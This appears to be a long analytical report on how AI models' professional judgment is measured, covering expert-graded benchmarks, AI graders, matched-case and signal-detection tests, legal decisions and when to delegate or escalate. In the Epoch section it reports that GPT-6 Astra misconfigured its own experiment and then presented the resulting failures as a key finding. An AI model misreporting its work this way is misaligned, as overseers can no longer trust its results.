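It is fair to compare 92.4% with 39.4% because both figures come from the same tasks. But the gap overstates the experts' lead, since they wrote the checklists and were likely to meet their own requirements. The graders also ranked the expert's answer first in 74% of direct comparisons. This is better evidence because they could prefer an answer that did badly on the checklist, though having just marked the checklist may have influenced them.

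The way the tasks were chosen also lowers the models' scores. Authors had to rewrite each question or its checklist until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the requirements, which took about 30 attempts on average. A requirement can remain after this process either because it takes judgment to meet or because nobody could have guessed it from the question. The company behind EuroExec, Sovrano AI, selected and paid the experts, so an independent replication would be valuable.

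### Harm from advice, and from missing advice

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer has had a severe reaction to the drug nivolumab but wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, involving her cancer doctor and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving her drugs to reduce the reaction, then going ahead with a slower infusion.

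Physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9. The doctor should take any action rated 7 or more, so leaving one out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is an error of commission. A rating at either end of the scale means the error could cause severe harm, but an error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A test that looked only for bad recommendations would have given a perfect score to a system that made no recommendations. Wu and colleagues calculated that giving no advice at all could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. Compared with that, the worst system reduced the risk by about a third, and the best system avoided most of it.

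These figures are not forecasts of patient injuries. The strict grading program often records an omission when the advice implied an action without stating it. Many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might arrange anyway. The error rates matter most when nobody would supply what the advice left out.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians handled six cases each, with and without AI. The physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but still below leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 gave them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or the model's, so each included good recommendations that the other lacked.

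### Paid projects and a research group's own tasks

The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for, including architecture, video, data analysis and 3D design. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would find it at least as good. Few of these projects are high-stakes, but judging whether finished work is acceptable is closer to deciding whether to delegate it than calculating the percentage of criteria met.

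The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. AI agents were therefore matching professionals on about two projects in five a year after a result that, taken alone, could have led an evaluator to conclude that they lacked something basic to professional work.

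The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and grades the results by hand. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees, but every task would still have gone back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

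Hong (2026) repeated the exercise for Epoch in November with newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analysing a data centre.

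Judging other people's plans is a separate skill, and progress there is less clear. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily raise or lower a score by ten points, so these results do not show that models have become worse, but they do suggest that the best models have not caught up with experts at this task.

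### Can AI systems do the grading?

Expert grading is expensive, so most evaluators would like to use an AI grader instead. Arnal and colleagues used more than 4,000 hours of expert grading.

AI graders do well when the criteria are explicit and the answer is text. On PRBench, o4-mini agreed with human experts 80.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time. NOHARM's grading program also agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. Both comparisons are fair because the researchers checked the AI grader against individual experts, not against a key that several experts had already corrected. However, even if an AI grader applies a rubric exactly as an expert would, it misses whatever the rubric leaves out.

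AI graders do much worse when they have to inspect the work itself. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched the human results on older models. On two newer models, it accepted far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. A grader has to open the 3D file to see this, and AI agents are still weak at using 3D software.

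EuroExec's results are more favourable to AI graders than Arnal and colleagues suggest when they argue that human grading remains unmatched. Their AI grader put the six models in the same order as the experts did, and agreed with individual experts on rankings more than the experts agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues attribute this agreement to the AI grader's wider spread of scores, but that explanation is unconvincing because the statistic they used depends only on the order of the answers. The real problem is that the grader exaggerated the differences between models, rating Fable 5 at 4.5 out of 5 where the experts gave it 4.1, and Mistral Large at 2.7 where they gave it 3.0.

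The two studies support using an AI grader to compare systems with each other, but not to decide whether a system is good enough to replace a professional.

### Judgment, knowledge, effort or missing context?

A model might fall short of a professional because it lacks judgment, or because it doesn't know the relevant facts, stops too early, or doesn't have information that any employee would have.

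Missing knowledge explains part of the gap in medicine. The systems with the fewest severe errors on NOHARM were clinical products that search medical literature and guidelines before answering. These products also come with instructions designed for medical advice, so search may not be their only advantage. Missing knowledge seems to matter less in business, where EuroExec's experts rated the models relatively well on local rules and customs and lowest on reasoning. On PRBench, web search helped OpenAI's o3 and one of the Grok models, but no model with search scored above 40 on the harder tasks.

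There is good evidence that models do better when pushed to be thorough. Instructions to be complete improved the general-purpose models' results on NOHARM, so the models could already supply some of what they had left out. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticised the first one's work as a demanding client would, and the results improved. An evaluator who tests a model once, with a bare question, may therefore underestimate it. But knowing what a case requires is part of judgment, and a good doctor arranges follow-up without being told to be thorough. A hospital can still make up for a model's lack of this judgment by adding a sentence of instructions.

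The grocery memo shows how missing context can look like poor judgment. The task was to write one page, but the checklist required spending for each of five years and a comparison of labour costs. Someone who had worked for this chief executive might have known to include them, and a new employee could have asked. The model had only the task description and could not ask questions.

It is less clear that scores would rise if models received everything an employee has. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, and the model still produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one. That is only one case, but NOHARM gives a broader reason for doubt. Wu and colleagues made ten versions of every case by changing details that should not have affected the advice, such as past illnesses, and every model did worse on them. Most details in an employee's files and emails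 don't matter to the decision at hand, so giving an easily distracted model more of them could make it do worse.

The best evidence that models lack judgment itself comes from cases that the other explanations don't fit. GPT-6 Astra had set the answer limit itself and could see that 22% of the runs had returned nothing. It needed no inside information to suspect its own setup, though a second look might have been enough to catch the problem. In TASTE, the model only chooses between two proposals, so it cannot lose marks for leaving something out, but it might still lack knowledge that experts have gained by running such projects. One anecdote and 92 pairs are enough to take poor judgment seriously as an explanation, but not to say how much of the gap it accounts for.

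Evaluators could measure how much of the gap each explanation accounts for by running the same tasks under several conditions: with the question alone, with instructions to be thorough, with reference material, and with the files an employee would have. They should also give the question alone to outside experts who had no part in writing it. EuroExec's experts solved 92.4% of tasks that came from their own careers, using checklists they had written themselves. If outside experts solved only half of those tasks from the question alone, much of the apparent gap in judgment would be due to missing context.

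## Can evaluators test whether a model notices the details that matter?

A work sample can show that a model made a poor decision, but it seldom shows which fact the model overlooked. Evaluators can find out by giving the model two versions of a case that differ in one detail. The decision should change if the detail matters and stay the same if it doesn't. In medical tests of this kind, models have often kept their original diagnosis after the key evidence changed. Legal tests are harder to interpret, because judges are sometimes swayed by details that are not legally relevant.

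### A matched set of cases

Here is a made-up message to a clinic.

> A 38-year-old lawyer has had a headache since yesterday. It built up over several hours and feels like a tight band around her head. She has no fever, weakness or trouble with her vision. She returned to work six days ago. Does a doctor need to see her today?

A sensible reply would suggest a painkiller and list the warning signs to watch for. An evaluator can then change one detail at a time.

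| Change to the message | Should a doctor see her today? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| The headache "reached its worst within a minute" | Yes, as an emergency, because she may have bleeding around the brain |
| She "gave birth" six days ago instead of returning to work | Yes, because dangerous high blood pressure can develop after a birth |
| She is a cleaner, not a lawyer | No |
| The message has three spelling mistakes | No |

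The sudden onset is fairly easy to catch because it describes the headache itself and is a well-known warning sign. The birth is harder to catch because it comes up in passing. An evaluator could make the birth even harder to notice by moving it into a long medical record.

A matched set of messages shows which facts a model uses. Removing the whole situation, as Krumm and colleagues did, shows only whether people use the description at all. The evaluator should run both the original and the edited messages more than once, because if the advice on the original varies from run to run, some of the changes after an edit are noise.

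### Hits and false alarms

A model could catch every important detail by changing its advice after every edit. Evaluators can guard against this with signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s to study how well people pick out faint signals. It scores how often the model changes its advice after edits that matter (the hit rate) together with how often it does so after edits that don't (the false-alarm rate).

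Suppose an evaluator makes 100 edits of each kind to routine cases like the headache.

| | Changed advice after relevant edits | Changed advice after irrelevant edits | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.8 |

The last column measures how well the model tells the two kinds of edit apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For model A, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0. For model B, it is 0.52 − (−1.28), or 1.8. A model that reacted equally often to both kinds of edit would have a d′ of zero.

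Model A catches more of the dangerous cases, but only because it changes its advice so readily. If the clinic told model B to be cautious enough to catch 90% too, the theory predicts false alarms on about 30% of the irrelevant edits, half of model A's rate. This assumes that the model's level of suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of case. The evaluator can check that assumption by testing the model at several levels of caution.

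How cautious the model should be is a separate question that depends on how much harm each mistake does. Missing a bleed around the brain is far worse than booking an unnecessary appointment, so a clinic that had to use one of the two models as it is might reasonably choose model A.

There is some evidence that models react to irrelevant changes. NOHARM results dropped when Wu and colleagues altered unimportant details, and Warner and colleagues found that the order of the answer options could affect models' results, especially those of smaller models and Grok 4. These findings concern only false alarms, while calculating d′ also requires a hit rate on comparable cases.

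### The lens model

Someone has to edit every matched case, and the edited cases may not resemble real patients. The lens model, devised by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, lets evaluators use real cases as they are. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024) describes the model's three parts: the true state of affairs, the cues a person can perceive, and the person's judgment. A physician, for example, cannot see a disease directly and has to judge it from symptoms and test results.

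Suppose an evaluator has the records of 300 newborn babies, including how ill each one became on a ten-point scale. A model reads the early records and predicts the rating. The evaluator then fits two linear rules, which are weighted sums of cues such as temperature and heart rate. One rule predicts how ill the babies became, and the other predicts what the model will say. The lens model equation connects them:

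r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the model's judgments and what happened.
- Re is how well the best linear rule predicts what happened. It is low when the cues are poor.
- Rs is how well a linear rule reproduces the model's judgments. It is low when the model is inconsistent or uses the cues in a more complicated way.
- G is the correlation between the two rules' predictions. It is high when the model gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
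- C is the correlation between what the two rules leave unexplained. It is positive when the model tends to depart from its own linear rule in the same cases, and in the same direction, as the outcomes depart from theirs.

With G = 0.9, Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.9 and C = 0.3, the first half of the equation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65. The second half is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.08. The total is about 0.73, so nearly all of this model's accuracy comes from weighting the cues sensibly.

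C reflects accuracy that no linear rule captures, but a positive C does not establish tacit skill. A model could get one by following a rule that anyone can write down, if the rule concerns combinations of signs, like the one Militello's nurses used. A weighted sum cannot fully represent such a rule. C also rises if the evaluator left a useful cue out of the rules, such as a note about the mother's fever. With few cases, it can be positive by chance. A C of zero would not rule out tacit skill either, since an expert may weight the cues very well without being able to state the weights.

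Random variation in the judgments also lowers C. An evaluator can reduce this variation in an AI model's ratings by averaging them over many runs of each case.

The lens model can't easily separate cues that occur together. A very sick baby usually has several bad signs at once, so the evaluator may not be able to tell which of them the AI used. Matched cases can show which, so an evaluator might use the lens model to find cues that seem to get too much or too little weight, then edit those cues one at a time.

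### When new evidence should flip the diagnosis

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest matched-case test of medical AI discussed here, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The researchers took patient cases from a database and had a language model replace the evidence that separated the correct diagnosis from its closest rival. This made the rival diagnosis correct and left the rest of the case unchanged.

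The table is calculated from the rates that Chen and colleagues published. The last three columns cover only pairs in which the system got the original case right.

| System | Original cases right | Switched to the new diagnosis | Kept the old diagnosis | Gave another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
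| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to this error because they keep the old diagnosis more often, but this comparison overrates the weaker models. Lingshu-7B kept the old diagnosis least often of the five, mostly because so many of its answers fitted neither version. GPT-5 did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen3-32B on correct switches. Its better performance on the original cases did not help it respond to the change, but did not clearly hurt either.

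A model that fails to switch may still have noticed the key evidence. GPT-5 ignored that evidence altogether in just over 35% of its errors. In the others it acknowledged the evidence but analysed it too little or explained it away. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* proposes judging medical answers by whether they take account of the relevant facts about the patient, but a grader who only checked that an answer mentioned those facts would have passed many of GPT-5's mistakes.

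The way Chen and colleagues chose the pairs may have made the test too hard. They kept only cases in which the database gave the correct diagnosis and its rival almost the same probability, so the two were hard to tell apart even in the original versions. They also kept a pair only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) agreed that the edited case pointed to the new diagnosis. These models evidently recognised a correct answer they were shown much more often than they reached it themselves. Four physicians then checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%, but they were also reviewing proposed answers, so their approval shows that the answers are defensible but not that a doctor would have reached them unaided.

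Chen and colleagues also built a system, ECR-Agent, that makes Qwen3-32B check the evidence for and against each diagnosis. With it, the model got both versions right in 24% of pairs, up from 12%. Most of that gain came from solving more of the original cases. When the model solved the original, it switched to the right diagnosis for the other version 35% of the time, up from 29%. All these models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may do much better.

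### Cases built to defeat habit

Psychologists call the underlying error the Einstellung effect. In 1942 Abraham Luchins showed that people who had learned one method for a series of puzzles kept using it when a simpler one would have worked. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (M-ARC), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke the same error in medical AI.

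One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner and has no brain. One of the answer options is a brain bleed, a familiar complication of these drugs. Another question involves a doubtful blood pressure reading, which would usually be repeated, but the patient's limb has been amputated. OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring the pressure on the forehead with special cuffs that do not exist.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. The physicians had two hours, or 72 seconds per question, and might have done better with more time. A panel had judged the questions reasonable for a new medical graduate, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the models' errors.

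Kim and colleagues also used an irrelevant edit to measure confidence. They asked each question 15 times, varying the patient's age by up to ten days, which matters medically only for young infants. The best models often gave the same wrong answer every time, which Kim and colleagues count as overconfidence.

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) describes similar failures on four clinical reasoning tasks, where models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it to the case. It concludes that making models larger will not be enough to fix this. Tests of existing models cannot establish that conclusion, and larger models in the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families generally did better than smaller ones on M-ARC.

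Warner and colleagues also used M-ARC, and the average score across their models was only 36.8%. Many of those models were small, so the average is weak evidence of how well the best ones did. The questions and answers are public, so a newer model could have seen them in training.

M-ARC measures something narrower than clinical judgment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to see such cases, and say they have not yet formally validated the test as a measure of the Einstellung effect. A model that fails on a patient without a brain might still handle ordinary exceptions well, such as the woman who has just given birth.

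### When a detail is missing

Sometimes a model needs to notice that a necessary fact is missing. In M-ARC, 53% of the questions let the candidate ask for more information. Evaluators can build a matched pair by deleting a fact that the decision depends on. For example, if the message to the clinic didn't say how quickly the headache began, a good reply would ask.

MetaMedQA, a benchmark by Maxime Griot and colleagues (2025), includes medical questions with missing information or no correct option, where the model should say that it cannot answer or that none of the answers is right. Kim and colleagues cite its main finding, that models were much more confident than their accuracy justified and did not recognise their limitations. A model that always declined to answer would get every incomplete question right but be useless, so an evaluator should report how often a model declines complete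 questions and how often it declines incomplete ones, rather than a single accuracy figure that combines the two.

These rates may differ between fields. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) studied ten open models and found that how well their confidence matched their accuracy varied by medical specialty and question type. A model might recognise that a heart case is incomplete but miss this in a psychiatric case.

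*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 30 management problems that were vague, incomplete or contradictory. The models' advice improved after people cleared up the ambiguities, most of all in how well it followed the stated constraints. When given instructions based on false assumptions, some models challenged the assumptions and others went along with them.

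A model can also remove uncertainty that somebody else has recorded. "Possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, while "pneumonia" may lead straight to treatment, and the next doctor or AI system to read the model's summary cannot tell that "possible" is missing. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three fairly small models summarise or simplify 1,200 clinical documents. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the uncertain statements into definite ones. Telling them to preserve uncertainty did not fully solve the problem. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, because reviewers found that the labelling program was right only 82% of the time. Still, random labelling errors would not explain why the models leaned so strongly towards certainty.

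### Which details should sway a judge?

In medicine, what happens to the patient can often show which details mattered, but law seldom offers such a check. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case and varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent but did not mention the defendant's character.

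In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The model followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, and they could not prompt it to behave more like the judges. It resembled the 91 students at elite law schools who had decided the same case in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024).

GPT-4o did better than the judges if precedent should count and sympathy should not, but it failed if the standard is what experienced judges decide. The judges may have been exercising a tacit sense of what was fair, or they may have been biased without realising it, and the experiment cannot show which.

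To explain the model's behaviour, Posner argued in an April 2026 lecture that AI learns the "official story" of law from published opinions, without the motives behind them (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). The judges' silence about the defendant fits his explanation well. If sympathy influences decisions but judges never write about it, a model trained on their opinions has little chance to learn its influence.

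Posner also described a follow-up in which models decided which state's law should apply to a dispute. They applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors. The human results come from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges decided a car accident case. It found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions and no evidence that sympathy did. The 2016 result rests on about eight judges per version of the case, so it would be rash to treat sensitivity to sympathetic defendants as an established part of judicial skill. The finding that precedent has little effect is better supported. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries.

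There is better evidence that people weigh rules against fairness in a way models do not. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

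An evaluator could study this balance with a series of cases instead of a pair. The rule would stay the same while its result became steadily more unfair, from a small inconvenience to the loss of a family's home. The evaluator could then see whether and where a model starts to make exceptions, and compare that point with where judges start.

### Making the edits fair

Experts asked which details matter may name those that ought to influence them and overlook those that do, as the law professors' wrong prediction suggests. A safer method is to give different experts different versions of a case and compare their decisions. If most of those who read about the birth want to see the woman that day, and most of those who read the original message don't, the detail matters in practice. If an edit divides the experts, an evaluator should not score it as a simple hit or false alarm, but could still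 use the edit in a script concordance test.

An edit that looks irrelevant can still carry information. If the lawyer is changed to a cleaner, a thoughtful doctor might ask about cleaning products, because their fumes can cause headaches. That question would be reasonable, so the evaluator should count a false alarm only if the model changes its decision about the appointment.

Other edits create contradictions. If someone changed the woman's age to 78 but left in the birth, a model that hesitated might be reacting to the impossible story. The evaluator may have to change two or three facts to keep the case believable, and then can't be sure which one the model responded to. Reviewers who haven't seen the original can catch many of these contradictions by marking anything that seems odd.

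Finally, evaluators need people's scores on the same cases. Chen and colleagues compared only AI systems, so we don't know whether a doctor would have switched diagnosis more often than GPT-5 did. The physicians who took M-ARC got about a third of the questions wrong, and most of them missed the same 20 questions. On those 20, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% and the physicians 36%. Choosing questions the physicians missed was bound to make the model look better by comparison, but the scores still show that a model can correctly answer some questions that fool doctors.

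## Does safe delegation depend on this kind of judgment?

Delegating a decision means letting an AI system make it or carry it out without a person approving each case. A model that keeps its old diagnosis after the key evidence has changed seems poorly suited to this, but how much the weakness matters depends on how often such cases come up, how much harm the mistakes do, and whether anyone else would catch them. Users' willingness to delegate doesn't show that delegation is safe, since the medics in the In the Moment study tended to trust systems that decided as they did.

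There are three main positions. Some people hold that a system needs situational judgment because the worst harm comes from rare cases that nobody planned for. Others say that a good record of outcomes on a narrow task is enough, however the system reaches its decisions. A third group asks only that the system recognise when a case is beyond its limits and hand it to a person.

### Cases nobody planned for

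In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer the plane. They had no procedure for this because engineers had considered it practically impossible. With help from an instructor pilot who was travelling as a passenger, they steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The plane broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. A long record of ordinary flights could not have shown whether an autopilot could handle such a failure.

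People who think safe delegation requires judgment argue that delegation is most dangerous in cases nobody anticipated. Airlines and hospitals already have checklists and alarms for the failures they expect, so many of the remaining serious accidents involve something unexpected. Designers can't test a system on an exception they haven't imagined. Using many copies of one system adds to the risk, because they would probably all misread the same unusual case, whereas some doctors or pilots would get it right.

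However, famous rescues are a biased sample, because people also make unusual situations worse and those cases are rarely cited. Nobody can meet Kahneman and Klein's requirement of long practice for a truly unprecedented case, either. The DC-10 crew relied more on a general understanding of how aircraft fly, and on trial and error, than on recognising a familiar type of emergency. The argument is therefore stronger for cases that are rare for a system but familiar to experts, such as a headache six days after a birth.

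### Formulas that beat experts

The second position draws on decades of research comparing experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies, on questions like whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas usually did as well as the experts or better. In his 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies overwhelmingly found the same. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, covered 136 studies and called the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert.

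William Grove and colleagues published the full meta-analysis in 2000. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33–47% of studies and clearly less accurate in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, so formulas were usually at least as good as experts, and they are much cheaper.

The formulas can be very simple. For example, one might predict a graduate student's grades by adding up test scores, college grades and a rating of the references. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that such sums beat intuition even when the weights were far from ideal. Equal weights worked, as did weights fitted to an expert's own past predictions, so a copy of the expert's rule can predict better than the expert. One likely reason is that a formula, unlike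 a person, always gives the same answer to the same facts.

Meehl also raised the best-known objection. If a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema this week, but he has just broken his leg, an observer who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. Experts could beat formulas by spotting such exceptions, but Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 paper, quoted by CogSci Summaries, that clinicians left to themselves "identify too many 'exceptions'". In signal-detection terms, their false-alarm rate is so high that they would be more accurate overall if they always followed the formula.

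On this view, an organisation should define a task narrowly, measure what happens, and delegate if the results are good. A hospital, for example, can use a blood analyser without asking whether it has judgment. An organisation can also use this approach to split up a job that is too broad to delegate whole. Krasuski accepts that people mostly read a fire better than machines do, but says that machines are faster and more accurate at calculating how much water and how many crews it needs.

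This research is a limited guide to AI. The formulas used facts that somebody had already observed and recorded, so the studies provide little evidence about the ability to notice those facts. Average accuracy also counts every error equally, although missing the broken leg only makes a prediction about a trip to the cinema wrong, while a missed fact in high-stakes work can do serious harm. Unlike a fixed formula, a language model can give different advice on two runs of the same case, or change its advice because of an irrelevant detail. Human judges have the same weaknesses, which is why formulas compared well with them. Meehl's evidence supports trusting a procedure that has done well on measured outcomes, and an AI system still has to meet that standard.

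### Handing over the hard cases

The third position requires less than the first. A family doctor who can't treat a rare cancer is still safe if she refers the patient. Recognising trouble can also be easier than resolving it, as it was for the firefighter who ordered his crew out of the house with the basement fire.

Some limits require no judgment from the system. A clinic could send every pregnant patient to a doctor, and a taxi company could keep its cars off the road when it snows. Fixed rules like these are easy to check, but they cover only the exceptions that somebody thought of. For the others, the system has to notice for itself that a case is unusual. Noticing this is part of situational judgment as defined here, so the third position still requires some of that judgment, even though the system no longer has to choose the right action.

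Recognizing when to escalate may be the harder part of safe delegation. If a model overlooks the mention of a birth in a message about a headache, it has no reason to escalate. The cases it fails to hand over may therefore be the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

### What a rare failure costs

An invented example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose 1% of cases are exceptional. On routine cases, the AI makes a mistake 0.5% of the time and the human 1%. On exceptional cases, the AI fails 60% of the time and the human 20%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 cases. The last column gives each routine error a weight of 1 and each exceptional failure a weight of 10.

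| Who decides | Routine errors | Exceptional failures | All errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.95 | 6.0 | 10.95 | 64.95 |
| Human alone | 9.9 | 2.0 | 11.9 | 29.9 |
| AI, escalating 90% of exceptional cases | 4.95 | 2.4 | 7.35 | 28.95 |

The AI alone has a slightly lower error rate than the human, at 1.10% against 1.19%, but its average cost per case is more than twice as high, at 0.065 against 0.030. The human would have the lower average cost even if an exceptional failure cost less than ten times as much as a routine error, provided it cost more than about 1.24 times as much.

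The result is more sensitive to how common the exceptions are. If they made up one case in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the loss would be about 11 for the AI alone and about 12 for the human, even with exceptional failures ten times as harmful. An organisation may not know this frequency well, particularly if it doesn't record which cases were unusual.

With escalation, the person receives nine of the ten exceptional cases and fails on an average of 1.8 of them, while the AI keeps one and fails on it 60% of the time. The total loss falls to 28.95, or 0.029 per case, which is slightly lower than for the person alone. The AI has to escalate at least 88% of exceptional cases for the loss to stay lower. If the one it keeps is a case it always gets wrong, the loss rises to about 33, which is higher than for the person alone.

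The example so far assumes that the AI never hands over a routine case. If it hands over 5% of them, or about 50 cases, total harm rises slightly, to 29.2, because the person makes more routine errors than the AI. If each unnecessary handover also does a fiftieth as much harm as a routine error, for example by delaying treatment or interrupting a doctor, the total reaches 30.2, which is again more than the human would cause alone.

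These figures leave out staff time, and saving it is often the reason for delegating. Even with the false alarms, the person handles about 59 cases instead of 1,000. An organisation might reasonably accept a cost of 30.2 instead of 29.9 to save that time, especially if a shortage of doctors is keeping patients waiting.

### Do models know when to defer?

Most research on this question tests whether a model declines to answer a question, which is a simpler task than escalation. In September 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of two models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The newer model made about two-thirds fewer errors and gave almost as many right answers. This reduction in errors is large but falls short of the 88% that the invented example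 requires, and trivia questions differ greatly from professional cases.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that benchmarks encourage guessing because a wrong answer usually scores the same as "I don't know". They proposed telling the model how confident it must be and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

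t ÷ (1 − t).

With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90% sure. An evaluator could set the threshold for each kind of decision according to how much harm a mistake would do.

Other results from 2025 are less encouraging. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that were unanswerable, rested on false premises or lacked necessary information. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem. Models were also overconfident on MetaMedQA and M-ARC.

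The models that Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested on management problems differed in how readily they challenged false assumptions. This suggests that the tendency depends on how a company trains its model, and that an evaluator should measure it for each system and each new version.

A model that declines questions well may not escalate well at work, where it may have to interrupt a long task and give a person enough information to act.

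### Taking over from a machine

Escalation also depends on the person who receives the case. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch for trouble and take over when it comes. Research had already shown that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when little happens. An operator who seldom does the work also loses the skill to do it, but a case the automation can't handle probably requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

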